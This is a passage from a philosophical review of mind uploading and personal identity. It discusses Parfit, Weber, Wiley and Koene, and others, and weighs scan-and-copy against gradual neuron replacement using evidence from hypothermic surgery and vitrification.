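He compares a novelist, who does not mind which copies of her novel burn as long as one is left, with a painter, who would not be satisfied with a perfect reproduction of a burned canvas. Scanning a novel for Google Books can preserve the novel itself, while photographing a painting preserves only an image of it. Whether destructive uploading kills a person then depends on whether people are more like novels or paintings.

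Goldwater does not say whether people are like paintings, but he points out that the standard theories of personal identity treat them that way. This includes Locke's theory, which might have seemed the most favorable to uploading. In Locke's example, a prince's soul enters a cobbler's body and carries the prince's memories with it, as a posted letter carries its words. A brain transplant likewise moves the memories along with the brain that holds them. An upload receives only the contents of the memories, as if by fax. So the intuition that the prince goes where his soul goes does not directly support uploading.

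A follower of Parfit could reply that a person is a particular thing, like a painting, but of a kind that can survive a stage as mere information if nobody uses that information to make two people. Goldwater's argument does not exclude this, because he sets aside restrictions on branching. The follower would then have to defend the ban on branching against Olson's objections.

Walker had already classed people with novels ten years earlier. He borrows a distinction from the nineteenth-century philosopher Charles Peirce, who observed that a page may contain about twenty instances of the word "the" although English has only one such word. Philosophers call the word a type and its instances tokens. People can still read *Hamlet* even though Shakespeare's manuscript is lost. Walker thinks a person is likewise a type, and that each body or upload is a token of it.

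Walker's distinction between types and instances lets him agree with both sides. The bodily view is true of instances, so a destructive scan ends one. The psychological view is true of types, so the person can continue in a thousand uploads without contradiction. BioDave still has a better claim to be Dave than DigiDave does, because he is the same instance as well as the same type. Walker thinks this also explains why people hesitate to lose an instance in Parfit's teletransporter just to avoid three weeks in a spaceship, but choose the replica when they face a stroke.

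Walker's view implies a clear answer to one of Olson's puzzles. In the puzzle, two societies hold a scan of the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's brain, made shortly before his death in 1951. The British society wants to question a replica, to spare the man himself distress, while the Austrian society wants to bring him back as a tourist attraction. Olson finds nothing they would do differently, although a replica is surely not the original. On Walker's view, both societies would get a new instance of the same Wittgenstein, so the British plan to spare him would fail.

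Walker concedes that something dies, and a person facing the scanner may think that they are that thing. Olson argues that nobody could be a type or pattern, because people change, if only by falling asleep, and patterns do not. Rearranging chairs from a square into a circle, for example, replaces one pattern with another without changing either. Goldwater, defending Walker's side, replies that abstract things can change, as when an author revises a novel, and that even if abstract things do nothing, the bodies that carry them do. Similarly, someone who believes in souls can say "I can run fast" and mean that their body can.

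The comparison with revised novels raises a difficulty for Walker, because an upload, unlike a printed copy of *Hamlet*, starts to change as soon as it wakes. If the type includes every detail of Dave's mind at the moment of the scan, DigiDave stops being an instance of it almost at once, as the living Dave would have. If the type is loose enough to allow for growth, two uploads of Dave might count as one person after ten years apart, even if their characters had become very different. Walker treats such divergence as a less serious objection and concentrates on the moment of waking, but the later years matter more to someone who hopes to live for centuries as an upload.

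### Whether going slowly helps

The main support for survival in the previous section was the gradual replacement of Dave's brain over 100 months. Goldwater accepts that a thing can survive the replacement of its parts but denies that this has anything to do with uploading. If someone replaced a sheet of paper bit by bit, nobody elsewhere would receive a fax. Likewise, Dave with a silicon brain would be a cyborg, still in one place, and his survival would be no reason to think he could survive as a transmitted file. Goldwater therefore rejects Chalmers's step from gradual to instant uploading.

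Joe Corabi and Susan Schneider are also pessimistic about gradual uploading. According to Olson, they argue that uploading would put a gap in a person's existence and that material things cannot have such gaps, though he says he cannot follow their argument for the second claim. Goldwater reports that they also object that, however long the process takes, there must be a "dramatic moment" when the computer assembles the data and the functional copy comes into being. Chalmers replied that they had misunderstood the procedure, because replacing neurons one at a time involves no such moment.

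Goldwater thinks they were discussing different procedures, and this seems right. If technicians collected data from a brain for eight years and then switched on a computer, the objection about a sudden birth would still apply, despite the slow pace. It fails if each device takes over its neuron's work before the next replacement begins. This does not answer someone who thinks that people are organisms, but it leaves room for Weber's position in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading* that people could survive gradual replacement but not a scan.

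### Souls, hidden selves and machines that feel nothing

Some philosophers think that a person's identity is a further fact, beyond all the physical and psychological ones. The traditional candidate is a soul, which a brain scan would miss. Walker notes that God might give the computer a soul, but the scan would not have put it there.

Gäb (2023), in *Should You Upload Your Mind?*, reaches a similar position without relying on a soul. He imagines a cable that replaces everything in your mind with what is in his. When he looks at a flower, you see the same flower and feel exactly what he feels, but there are still two experiences, and one of them is yours. Gäb calls whatever makes an experience someone's own the "minimal self". He can imagine having been a Polynesian fisherman in the eighteenth century, with another body and other memories, so he concludes that his minimal self is only accidentally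 attached to Sebastian Gäb's body and mind.

If survival depends on a minimal self, an upload could have all of Gäb's memories and still not be him. It could also be him, because nobody knows what a minimal self needs to survive. Gäb says he does not even know how his own lasts from one day to the next. His argument therefore supports uncertainty more than the claim that uploading kills. He concludes that a dying person should probably upload because they have nothing to lose. That advice would not suit a healthy thirty-year-old, who has decades to lose, or even a patient who would have to be scanned some months before their expected death.

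The thought experiments are also weaker than they look. An organism theorist can say that the cable case involves two experiences because it involves two working brains. Imagining life as a fisherman does not show that one could have been him, just as imagining water without hydrogen does not show that such water could exist. Goldwater adds that even if a self could move between bodies, nothing about a scan explains how technicians would make it do so.

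The remaining reason for pessimism is that if computers cannot be conscious, nobody wakes up after uploading, and the question of identity does not arise. Bekkers and Ciaunica defend a version of this view in *Position* (2026). They write about AI in general, and their central case is a choice between unplugging a machine that begs for its life and unplugging a premature baby's incubator. They would unplug the machine, which they describe as "at best a functional mimic".

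Their reasons come from a theory they call Biological Idealism, in which experience is fundamental and the physical world is how experience appears from outside. A conscious subject appears as a living body that maintains itself against decay. They compare particular experiences, such as seeing red, to waves, and the underlying process of being alive to the pool of water in which waves form. On this view, the baby has the pool even in dreamless sleep, while a computer has no pool and so can't have experiences. By the same reasoning, an emulation of Dave would describe his childhood fluently without being a conscious subject.

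Bekkers and Ciaunica are right that functionalism is a philosophical position, not an established scientific fact. They accept that the same is true of their own theory, since they hold that evidence alone cannot decide between such views. They prefer theirs because they find it simpler and more coherent. The weak point in their argument is their answer to whether a machine might have waves without a pool. They say this would be so unlike human experience that it would need a different word from "consciousness". That answer is only about what to call the machine's state, but someone deciding whether to be scanned wants to know whether the upload would feel anything.

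Bekkers and Ciaunica's theory offers a way to resist Chalmers's replacement argument, because it bases consciousness on the self-maintenance of a living body and not on the organisation of neurons. The theory implies that an emulation in a robot is not conscious, because it has no living body. Halfway cases are harder to judge. A man with a silicon brain and an otherwise living body still breathes, digests and heals, so it is much less clear whether the theory should count him as conscious.

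## The case that only an unbroken process preserves a person

Surgeons could replace Dave's neurons one at a time, or technicians could scan his brain and build a new one. In principle, both methods could produce the same silicon brain. Weber thinks Dave might survive the slow replacement but not the scan, a position he calls selective optimism. Olson once doubted that anybody held it. Its defenders have to explain what the slow replacement preserves that the scan loses, even though the person who wakes up would be the same in every detail.

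### Distance and speed

Wiley and Koene (2016), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, argue that nobody can consistently accept one method and reject the other. They compare versions of the two methods that produce the same object. Technicians use Dave's scan to build a brain of artificial neurons, rather than running it on an ordinary computer, and this brain matches, down to the last atom, the one he would have had after gradual replacement. They also assume that both procedures work perfectly, since people who say "it would just be a copy" usually grant that the copy would be perfect.

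They connect the two methods through instant replacement, the limiting case in Chalmers's argument. In their version, the artificial neurons first learn to imitate their biological counterparts inside the brain. Then someone flips a master switch, and they all take over at once.

Wiley and Koene begin by comparing instant replacement with scanning, which seems to move Dave across the room. Instant replacement seems to leave him where he is, but it also involves movement, because an artificial neuron cannot sit in exactly the same place as the neuron it replaces. Wiley and Koene put the distance between their centres at 10 to 100 microns (thousandths of a millimetre), which adds up to between 860 and 8,600 kilometres over 86 billion neurons. If all those small moves are harmless, it is hard to see why a single move of a few metres should kill.

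Wiley and Koene conclude that distance is irrelevant to whether Dave survives, because they find two proposals for how it could matter indefensible. One is a cutoff, so that Dave survives a move of 93 centimetres but not one of 94. The other is that survival fades with distance, so that an upload in the next bed might be 80% Dave and 20% somebody new, while an identical upload down the corridor would be only 30% Dave.

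Wiley and Koene then treat speed in the same way. Replacement could take 100 days, one day or an instant, and again they see only a cutoff or a blend and reject both. If instant replacement is equivalent to both scanning and gradual replacement, then scanning and gradual replacement are equivalent to each other. Wiley and Koene believe that Dave survives both, but they think someone could consistently deny that he survives either.

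An obvious reply is the heap objection again, that small differences can add up. Wiley and Koene answer that everyone already agrees that a large mound is a heap and a single grain is not, whereas people disagree about whether the two ends of the uploading series differ at all. Until somebody explains how speed could affect identity, they prefer the simpler theory that it doesn't. They also suspect human bias, because people worry about distances they can see and ignore microns, while much smaller aliens might draw the line elsewhere.

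### The ship of Theseus and immanent causation

Parfit's repaired ship is a version of the ship of Theseus, an ancient puzzle in which, as Weber points out, the replacement is always gradual. If the ship's keepers burned it one night and built an exact match by morning, hardly anyone would say that the old ship was still in the harbour. Similarly, a car with new brakes is the same car, but if mechanics scrap every part and assemble the same model from new ones, the result is a different car. For ordinary objects, then, speed does seem to matter. If people accepted Wiley and Koene's general claim that it doesn't, they would have to change their minds about much more than uploading.

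Weber agrees that it would be strange for identity to depend on speed alone. He thinks speed matters because a difference in speed usually comes with a difference in immanent causation, in which a thing's own earlier state produces its later state. A red ball is red at noon because it was red at eleven, whereas a fence that a painter turns red is changed by something else. On his account, an ordinary object lasts only if enough immanent causation connects each of its stages to the next.

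Suppose that one of Michelangelo's statues has crumbled over the centuries. Weber says that even if restorers collected all the original matter and arranged it exactly as before, they would have made a replica, because the old statue's shape would not have produced the new one's in the right way. Not everyone will extend this judgement to every reassembled object. A watchmaker who takes a watch apart for cleaning and reassembles it gives the owner back the same watch, even though for a while there was only a tray of parts. Perhaps the difference is that each cog kept its shape, while none of the statue's shape remained in the dust.

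To connect immanent causation with the speed of replacement, Weber imagines an object with 100 identical parts. A new part takes three units of time to settle in and then counts as old. The level of immanent causation is the share of old parts among all the parts that produce the object's next state. If someone replaces one part per unit of time, three parts are always settling in after the start, so the level is 97%. At five parts per unit it is 85%, and at ten it is 70%. If someone replaces all 100 parts at once, it is zero.

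During gradual uploading, each silicon neuron becomes part of Dave's brain by working alongside the rest of it while most of the brain is still old. A single object slowly turns from a biological brain into a silicon one. After instant replacement or a scan, the silicon brain starts out made entirely of parts that have never worked in Dave's brain. Weber concludes that the silicon brain is a second object and that Dave's brain no longer exists.

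To extend the argument from brains to people, Weber also needs the premise that a person survives only as long as the same brain, or whatever it gradually turns into, continues to support a mental life. Supporters of Parfit's Narrow criterion and some biological theorists accept something like this. Weber adds that even someone who identifies the person with the whole organism could prefer the gradual method, which leaves the rest of the body alive.

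A supporter of Parfit's Wide criterion would reject the premise, and the facts about ships or statues don't require them to accept it. Wiley and Koene compare a person to a song, much as Walker classed people with novels. So Weber has not shown that scanning kills. But he says he aims only to show that his own preference for the gradual method is not irrational. He seems to have done so, because Wiley and Koene asked for a relevant difference between the two methods, and immanent causation is a plausible one.

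It is less clear that instant replacement lacks immanent causation. Wiley and Koene's artificial neurons behave as they do because each has learned from one of Dave's neurons while inside his head. Weber would say that they are still not part of the brain, since they have only monitored its neurons and played no active part in its work. But that depends on where he draws the brain's boundary, and a critic could draw it elsewhere.

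He also doesn't specify how long a silicon neuron takes to settle in, which is the number a patient would most want to know. Suppose the operation lasts eight hours. If settling in takes a minute, only about 0.2% of the brain is unsettled at any time, and Dave should be safe. If it takes a day, every part of his brain is unsettled when the operation ends, and the level of immanent causation has fallen to zero. Nobody knows how to measure the settling time, or even whether it exists.

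Weber accepts that he has to choose between Wiley and Koene's two options, a cutoff and a blend. He suggests that a person survives completely above some threshold of immanent causation, and that some cases below it are borderline, with no definite fact about survival. He argues that ships and cars already have borderline cases, so it would be surprising if people did not. It is much harder to believe this about oneself. Weber thinks this is because people imagine their own future from the inside, and nobody can imagine having a borderline case of an experience. He takes this to be a limit of imagination, not evidence that borderline survival is impossible.

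### Streams and the capacity for them

Some philosophers hold a stream-of-consciousness theory, on which a person lasts as long as a single stream of experience continues, whether or not the brain does. The strict version appealingly explains why Dave seems safe during gradual uploading, since he is awake and his experience never stops. But it also implies that a person ceases to exist on falling into dreamless sleep and that a different person wakes up in the morning.

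The philosopher Barry Dainton has a version that avoids this because, as Wiley describes it, it requires only the potential for continuous experience. A woman in dreamless sleep is not experiencing anything, but a loud noise would wake her, so she keeps her capacity for experience through the night and therefore survives. On the strict version, she survives only if sleep is never completely without experience.

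A defender of the strict version might argue that a sleeping brain is so active that some dim stream of consciousness must continue below the level of awareness, an argument Wiley describes. General anaesthesia makes this harder to believe because it reduces brain activity much further, though it does not stop it. If a patient under anaesthesia has no experience at all, the strict version implies that the patient does not survive the anaesthesia.

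Wiley doubts that an appeal to streams of consciousness could favour the original person over an upload. If technicians scan someone without harming them, the last thought before the scan leads to a next thought in each of two brains, and neither person notices a break. A stream theorist can reply that a stream must actually continue, not just seem to. But then the theorist must explain what makes it continue when nobody could feel the difference. The natural candidate is the brain that has the capacity for experience, which brings Dainton's version close to Weber's.

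### Brains that stop and start again

Some operations on the aorta, the body's main artery, require surgeons to stop the patient's circulation. In a technique called deep hypothermic circulatory arrest, they first cool the patient to slow the brain's metabolism, which protects the brain for a time from the lack of blood. *The Role of Deep Hypothermia in Cardiac Surgery* gives 30 to 40 minutes as the longest arrest that doctors consider safe for the brain.

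Surgical teams can track the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, using an electroencephalogram (EEG). *Perioperative electroencephalography in cardiac surgery with hypothermic circulatory arrest* (McDevitt, Gul and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 40 studies of heart surgery with circulatory arrest, covering 3,287 patients. As the brain cools, its activity breaks into bursts with longer and longer gaps between them, until the signal goes flat. Researchers often define a flat signal as less than two microvolts for two or three minutes. Rewarming reverses the sequence. *Quantitative Electroencephalography Monitoring in Type A Aortic Dissection Surgery* likewise describes activity that gradually returned to its original continuous pattern.

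The temperature at which activity stops varies from patient to patient. In *Deep hypothermic circulatory arrest* (2001), Stecker, Cheung and colleagues found that only 60% of patients had a flat signal by the time they reached 18 °C or had been cooling for 30 minutes. Only a temperature below 12.5 °C or more than 50 minutes of cooling reliably indicated a flat signal. So Wiley is too confident when he writes that neurons stop working below about 21 °C.

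A flat EEG does not prove that every neuron is inactive, because scalp electrodes record the combined signals of many cells and can miss scattered activity. But activity too faint to detect seems unlikely to sustain a stream of consciousness.

Patients do recover from such cooling, but not always completely. The Independent Cryonics Educators Program's *The various meanings of “death”* is a teaching sheet on cryonics, which means storing people at very low temperatures after legal death in the hope of reviving them. It claims that people have recovered from the cooling "with no adverse neurological consequences", in one case from 9 °C, but gives no reference for that case. McDevitt and colleagues, however, found that between 0 and 21% of patients, depending on the study, had neurological problems afterwards, ranging from confusion to paralysis. In most of the few studies that followed children's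 development, a longer period of electrical silence was associated with worse outcomes.

Even in the worst of these studies, about four patients in five had no reported neurological problem. *Structural brain preservation* concludes that the procedure stops the brain's electrical activity without a major effect on long-term memory or personality. Short-term memory is more likely to depend on what brain cells are doing at the time, so a patient might lose the memory of the last moments before the operation.

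Accidents have interrupted people's lives for longer. *Survival from cardiac arrest at a core temperature of 14.0 °C* (Kano, Nagama and colleagues, 2026) describes a 70-year-old woman who fell near her home in Sapporo, Japan, and could not get up. The air temperature was about −10 °C. When the ambulance crew reached her, her heart had stopped, her pupils were wide and her jaw was stiff. Her body temperature was 14.0 °C when she arrived at the hospital. Doctors gave her chest compressions but had to interrupt them for about 20 minutes while they connected her to a machine that oxygenated and warmed her blood. They restarted her heart when her body had warmed to 25.6 °C. She regained consciousness on the fourth day and went home on the 68th, able to live independently.

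Her brain's electrical activity very probably stopped, given her temperature and cardiac arrest, but Kano and colleagues report no EEG, so nobody can say exactly when. They cite one adult who survived accidental cooling to an even lower temperature, 13.7 °C.

On the strict stream theory, the woman died in the street and a stranger with her memories went home. Wiley notes that people don't regard such patients as doppelgangers, and infers that everyone has already accepted that identity does not require an unbroken stream. This seems to count heavily against the strict theory, and against any theory on which the brain must stay electrically active. A defender could still insist that a stranger went home, since no medical test could show otherwise.

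The case does not help decide between Weber's view and the psychological view. The woman kept the same brain, and the brain kept her memories and character, so her recovery cannot show which mattered. Dainton's version can accommodate her too, but only with a broad reading of "capacity for experience". A loud noise would not have woken her at 14 °C, and if she still had the capacity, she could exercise it only after hours of warming and a restarted heart.

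Cold surgery slows the brain's chemistry but does not halt it, so a defender of the unbroken-process view could point to the chemistry that continues. Vitrification, or cooling to a glass-like state, stops that chemistry much more completely. *Persistence of Long-Term Memory in Vitrified and Revived Caenorhabditis elegans* (2015), by Natasha Vita-More and Daniel Barranco, tested whether a roundworm's memory could survive vitrification.

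*Persistence of Long-Term Memory in Vitrified and Revived Simple Animals* (Vita-More, 2015) describes an experiment in which researchers trained very young worms to associate food with the smell of benzaldehyde. They kept the worms in dishes with food and wiped the lids with the chemical every hour for eight hours. They then vitrified some of the worms in liquid nitrogen and revived them. Five days after the training, when the worms were adults, the researchers put them on a plate with the smell at one end and recorded where they went. They tested ten groups of at least 100 worms each, some of them untrained or uncooled. The trained worms responded twice as strongly as the untrained ones, whether or not they had been cryopreserved. Worms that the researchers had frozen slowly also kept the response.

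Alcor, a cryonics organisation of which Vita-More was a long-standing member, paid for the experiment. According to *Extending biostasis to pregnancy*, co-written by someone who worked on the study, nobody has independently replicated it. The memory was very simple, as is a roundworm's nervous system. If the result holds up, at least one learned response can survive in a nervous system that has completely stopped working.

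Experiments on mammalian tissue, such as the mouse hippocampus that German and colleagues rewarmed, support the same conclusion, though they did not test an animal's memory. *Cryopreservation of human cortical organoids using vitrification* reports similar results for organoids, small pieces of human brain tissue grown in a laboratory. After rewarming, their electrical activity resembled that of organoids that had never been vitrified. Preliminary evidence suggests that vitrified organoids could be stored for more than a year with little harm.

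### Reawakening a brain or emulating it

Suppose that doctors in 2150 rewarm a preserved brain, repair it and restart it. Chalmers compares this kind of revival with a long coma. The cold patients strengthen his comparison because their brain activity stopped and restarted, while a comatose brain usually stays active.

Weber does not discuss preserved brains, but his account seems to allow a person to survive preservation. Immanent causation does not require activity. A rock causes its own later states by staying as it is, and a synapse in a vitrified brain might be strong in 2150 because it was strong in 2050. But if technicians slice the brain and build an emulation, the connection between earlier and later states runs through images, a data file and new hardware. The emulation would then be a copy, like the restorers' copy of Michelangelo's statue, however accurate.

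*We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (Khadangi, 2026) makes a similar distinction in a theory about which physical processes could be conscious subjects. The theory requires what Khadangi calls constitutive causal continuity, an unbroken chain in which earlier states of a process physically give rise to later ones. The process can gradually replace its parts, or stop and resume, as long as the relevant state passes along the physical chain. Continuity fails if the chain breaks and somebody rebuilds the process solely from a detached record.

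Khadangi writes about machines and does not apply this to stored brains, but it fairly clearly implies that suspension need not end a person, whereas slicing a brain and rebuilding the mind from a file apparently would. Survival depends on whether the original process continues or a new one takes over its work, so making a copy does no harm by itself.

An experiment on small language models shows how hard the difference would be to detect. In 12 trials, Khadangi saved a running model's state, shut the process down and started a new process from the saved file. The new process exactly matched a reference run in its outputs and in the internal states that Khadangi measured. The restart still counted as a break in continuity because the theory defines it as one. Wiley and Koene would probably take the exact match as a reason to drop the distinction, since they object to facts about identity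 that nobody could detect. Weber could reply that a perfect forgery of a painting is still a forgery, even if no laboratory can distinguish it from the original.

The line between continuing a process and rebuilding it is also less sharp than these examples suggest. Khadangi accepts that a process can move from one machine to another without losing continuity, although its state presumably travels as data. A defender of uploading could ask why transferring the data quickly preserves the process but storing it on a disk for ten years does not.

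Repairs raise a similar problem. On Weber's account, a new part settles into a brain by taking part in its work, and a stored brain isn't doing any. So every part replaced during storage is still new when the brain restarts, however slowly the repairers go. If they replaced 5% of the brain, 95% of the parts producing its next state would be old, but if they replaced 60%, only 40% would be. On this view, doctors should do as little as possible before restarting the brain and make any further replacements gradually once it is working. A brain that had to be mostly rebuilt first might be no better off than a scanned one.

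Dainton's version has its own difficulty with stored brains. A vitrified brain could have experiences only if somebody repaired it with technology that does not yet exist. If that counts as a capacity for experience, a disk holding Dave's scan might seem to have one too, since somebody could build hardware to run it. The best answer is probably that the capacity must belong to the same thing throughout. On that view, reviving the brain would be like repairing a seized engine, while running the scan would be like building another engine from a blueprint.

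If that is right, a person stored for decades at −130 °C could still have a chance of waking, but would lose it when a technician began to slice the brain for scanning.

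## The case that identity is not what matters

Optimists and pessimists about uploading disagree about whether the person who wakes up is the person who lay down for the scan. Most of them agree that this question is what matters, but Parfit did not. Olson rejects criteria of identity that exclude branching because they imply that making a second upload would prevent Dave from surviving. Parfit accepted this odd result and concluded that identity cannot be as important as it seems.

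### Dividing a brain

The argument builds on real operations in which surgeons cut the bundle of fibres connecting the hemispheres, the two upper halves of the brain, in a few people with severe epilepsy. *Why Our Identity Is Not What Matters*, a reprinted part of Parfit's 1984 book, describes an experimenter putting a pipe, out of sight, in one such patient's left hand and asking him to write down what it was. The hand slowly wrote P and I. Then the other hemisphere, apparently guessing from those letters, took over and finished the word as PENCIL. The first hemisphere regained control, crossed out the ending and drew a pipe. Parfit concludes that these patients have two streams of consciousness, each unaware of the other.

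Parfit then imagines a complete division, assuming that either half of his brain can do everything the whole did. He is an identical triplet, and an accident has fatally injured his body and his brothers' brains. Surgeons divide his brain and put one half into each brother's body. Two people wake up, each with his character, apparent memories of his life and a body very like his.

Parfit thinks he would have survived if the surgeons had moved his whole brain into one brother's body. People have also survived the loss of a hemisphere. So he would survive if one half of his brain were transplanted into a brother's body and the other half perished. In the imagined case, both halves are transplanted successfully, and the result has four possible descriptions: he survives as neither man, as one, as the other, or as both.

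The two men are exactly alike, so nothing could make the original man one of them rather than the other. He also can't be identical to both, because they are two people, who might live on different continents and one day play tennis without recognising each other. If we said that the pair together made up the original man, and one killed the other in a duel, it would be unclear whether this was murder or suicide, and how many people were left.

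The remaining description is that he survives as neither of the resulting people. If identity is what matters, the operation is then as bad as death, although either half of it alone would have saved him. Parfit (1971) asks in *Personal Identity*, "How could a double success be a failure?" He compares someone who regards division as death to a man who hears of a drug that could double his years of life and regards taking it as death. The only difference is that after division the extra years run side by side.

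Parfit concludes that his relation to each survivor contains everything that matters in ordinary survival, even though he is neither of them. Only uniqueness is missing, and that depends on what surgeons did to somebody else. The relation itself, which he takes to be psychological, is therefore what matters.

Someone who thinks people are whole organisms could reject Parfit's argument at its first step, by denying that a person goes wherever the brain goes. Parfit says such people are not making a mistake, and that he would need a different case to persuade them. He also expects that surgeons will never be able to divide the lower brain without damaging it, though he considers this obstacle merely technical. Uploading would remove it, since dividing an upload would only require copying a file.

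A larger gap between this case and uploading is that each survivor has half of the original living brain. The case therefore suggests that uniqueness does not matter, but it does not suggest that the brain is unimportant. Weber could accept everything Parfit says about division and still hold that a scan loses what matters. Parfit recognises that more is needed. He also claims that psychological continuity matters whatever causes it, which he presents separately as more controversial.

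### The traveller with days to live

The hardest test of that claim is the second half of Parfit's teletransporter story. The traveller has used the machine many times, but one day he presses the button and stays awake. An attendant explains that a new scanner records people without destroying them, and that he can soon talk to himself on Mars. Then a man in a white coat tells him that the scanner has damaged his heart and he will probably die within a few days, though the replica on Mars is healthy.

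The replica tries to console the traveller over the intercom. He loves the traveller's wife, will help to bring up the children, and can finish the traveller's book as well as the traveller could. The traveller finds this only a little comforting. When the traveller's heart fails, the replica will feel nothing and will live for another forty years.

Parfit calls this the Branch-Line Case. He finds it clear that the two men are different people, as BioDave and DigiDave seem to be. If identity is what matters, the traveller's prospects are nearly as bad as ordinary death, but Parfit claims that they are about as good as ordinary survival. The replica wakes with the traveller's memories, plans and affections, just as someone on an ordinary morning wakes with those they had the night before. If this relation would have been good enough had the scanner destroyed the traveller's body at once, it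 is hard to see how a few extra days of life on Earth could make it worse.

Many readers recoil from this view because the traveller on Earth is frightened and cannot look forward to the replica's experiences as his own. Parfit himself accepts that it makes a real difference whether the traveller or the replica will feel a given pain.

Parfit's own theory gives the traveller a further reason to complain. In a footnote to the 1971 paper, Parfit says that chains of continuity must run in one direction of time, so two branches are not continuous with each other. The replica is therefore continuous with the traveller as he was when he pressed the button, but not with the traveller who has since heard the diagnosis. The replica will never remember hearing it or what the traveller decided afterwards. So it is harder for the traveller to accept on his last evening that replication is "about as good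 as ordinary survival" than it was before he pressed the button.

A defender can reply that the person loses only a few days, and that people who forget the week before an accident do not think they died. The comparison helps, but someone who knew they were about to forget a week would still expect to wake up afterwards. The reply is also weaker when more time passes between the backup and the death. A father restored from a backup made four years before he died might have no memory of his three-year-old daughter.

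### Survival in degrees

The woman of fifty in the earlier example had few direct connections with herself at thirty, although an unbroken chain joined the two. Parfit thinks the direct connections matter more than the chain. If he is right, what matters in survival comes in degrees, whereas identity is all or nothing. Ordinary people would then gradually lose some of what matters as they age.

To make this easier to accept, Parfit imagines two people whose bodies grow together while they are unconscious. One hates red hair, votes Labour and plans to visit Venice. The other loves red hair, votes Conservative and plans to visit Padua. The person who wakes up wants to see both cities, is indifferent to red hair and is a floating voter. Parfit doubts that this is clearly either survival or death. Many people welcome treatments that change some of their traits, and he thinks only the very self-satisfied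 would regard such changes as fatal.

He suggests that people could talk about their lives in the same way. Someone who had changed a great deal could say "an earlier self did that" instead of "I did that". A friend might prefer to say "you did it", and neither would be mistaken, because they would agree about how much the person had changed.

This affects how to judge an imperfect scan. Under the invented cutoff of 500 connections used earlier, an upload with 510 would count as the original person and an upload with 490 would not, though their families could hardly tell the difference. If what matters comes in degrees, the upload with 490 has only very slightly less of it.

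### No further fact

A natural reply is that an upload may be more or less *like* Dave, but either Dave will wake up or he won't. Parfit thinks this reply assumes a further fact about identity, such as the presence of a soul or of Gäb's "minimal self".

Parfit's main argument against it uses a range of imaginary operations he calls the Combined Spectrum. Surgeons replace some of his cells with cells modelled on those of the actress Greta Garbo at age thirty. After the smallest operations, he is almost unchanged, except that he now enjoys acting. After larger ones, he has more of Garbo's memories and features and fewer of his own. At the far end, the surgeons destroy his whole body and build a replica of Garbo.

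Each operation replaces only a few more cells than the one before. The replica of Garbo at the end of the range is clearly not Parfit, so an optimist can't say that he survives every operation, as one could say of Dave when his neurons are gradually replaced. Either a few cells somewhere in the range make the difference between life and death, though no evidence could ever show which cells, or in some cases the question of whether Parfit survives has no answer. Parfit finds the second option less incredible.

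Parfit compares a person to a club that stops meeting. Years later, some of its members start a club with the same name and rules. If the old club had no rule about revival, there may be no answer to whether this is the same club, even though nothing about the club is unknown. Parfit calls such a question empty. He thinks "Am I about to die?" can also be empty for a person who knows everything that will happen to their brain and mind.

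The view could have been false. Parfit imagines a Japanese woman who seems to remember life as a Celtic warrior and correctly says where the warrior buried a bracelet. If most people could do something similar, we would have reason to believe that something other than a brain carries memories from one life to another, but Parfit knows of no such evidence.

Whether an upload is conscious is a separate question from whether it is the same person. In *The Unimportance of Identity*, Parfit imagines scientists who know all about an alien creature's nervous system and see it writhe after an injury. He thinks the creature either is or is not in pain, and that no choice of words could settle which. His view of identity therefore does not reassure someone who fears that an upload would feel nothing.

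Parfit gives a second argument in the same essay that identity does not matter. He imagines that he is partly paralysed and that his twin is dying of a brain disease. Surgeons could graft his head onto his twin's healthy body. On some views, the resulting person would be the twin. Parfit says he should accept the operation anyway, because the person would count as his twin only because of the new body below the neck, and having a new body would not matter greatly in itself. He argues more generally that if identity just consists in certain other facts, only those facts can be important.

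The philosopher Mark Johnston argues the opposite, that facts about brains and memories may be trivial in themselves but gain importance because they make up somebody's survival. Parfit replies that this treats language as more important than reality, because calling the result "survival" adds nothing to what happens. Parfit's reply is persuasive about the transplant but less so about our concern for other people, since a mother may care about her daughter's memories mainly because they are her daughter's.

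### A dilemma for transhumanists

Transhumanists hope to use technology to escape ageing, death and other human limits, sometimes by uploading themselves. Weir (2024) argues in *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* that the usual case for transhumanism depends on two incompatible views.

Transhumanists want to upload so that they can live much longer and better lives. Weir's example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "Letter from Utopia", whose imaginary writer signs off as the reader's possible future self. Weir thinks this kind of hope makes sense only on the intuitive view, on which identity is a deep, all-or-nothing fact. But to explain why uploading would work, transhumanists say that a person survives as long as patterns such as memories and values do. This is the reductive view, and if Parfit is right, it implies that identity does not matter. So transhumanists seem to need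 the intuitive view to justify wanting to upload and the reductive view to explain how they could survive it.

One reply is to keep the reductive view and deny that it makes identity unimportant. Ernest Sosa imagines someone who values cubes but is indifferent to six-sidedness. If this person learns that cubes just are six-sided solids with square faces, they should start to value such solids, not stop valuing cubes. Weir answers with someone who values amethyst because they believe it magically prevents drunkenness. If they learn that it is only violet quartz, they can reasonably lose interest. Which comparison fits depends on why people value their own futures. If they do so because they believe in something like a soul, they resemble the amethyst collector. But many people who have never believed in souls still value their own futures.

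Johnston offers a compromise in which identity normally matters, but in bizarre cases such as division a person can reasonably extend self-concern to people other than themselves. Weir points out that this is little use to transhumanists, who propose to make such cases common.

David Lewis tried to show that identity and psychological continuity always coincide by arguing that two uploads were two people all along, a view Olson also discusses. But if one of the two computers later breaks, the person running on it no longer exists, while someone psychologically continuous with that person is still running on the other. Lewis conceded that, in such a case, someone about to be scanned could reasonably want only a continuous successor, not their own survival.

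A transhumanist could instead adopt the intuitive view and use Chalmers's argument from gradual replacement to argue that uploading preserves identity. Weir replies that he could probably survive having 1% of his brain replaced by a Lego brick, but not having all of it replaced by Lego. Silicon circuits, unlike Lego, would do the brain's work, but Weir says this difference helps only if doing the same work preserves identity, which the argument was meant to prove. If identity depends on a soul, nobody has a way to check whether the soul moved to the upload.

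The remaining option is Parfit's own, which is to value continuity directly instead of identity. Weir thinks few people would want this. He is unsettled by the idea of leaving behind digital replicas who are not really him, and adds that anyone who does value continuity should avoid enhancements that would greatly alter their mind.

A reductionist has a good answer to Weir's first point. If there is no deeper fact about identity, the person who wakes in Weir's bed tomorrow will not be Weir in any deeper sense either. If that makes being uploaded less valuable, it makes waking from an ordinary night's sleep less valuable by the same amount, so it gives no reason to prefer sleep, provided the cause of continuity does not matter. Weir's second point is a serious objection to plans to become a superintelligence, but a much weaker one to a faithful emulation.

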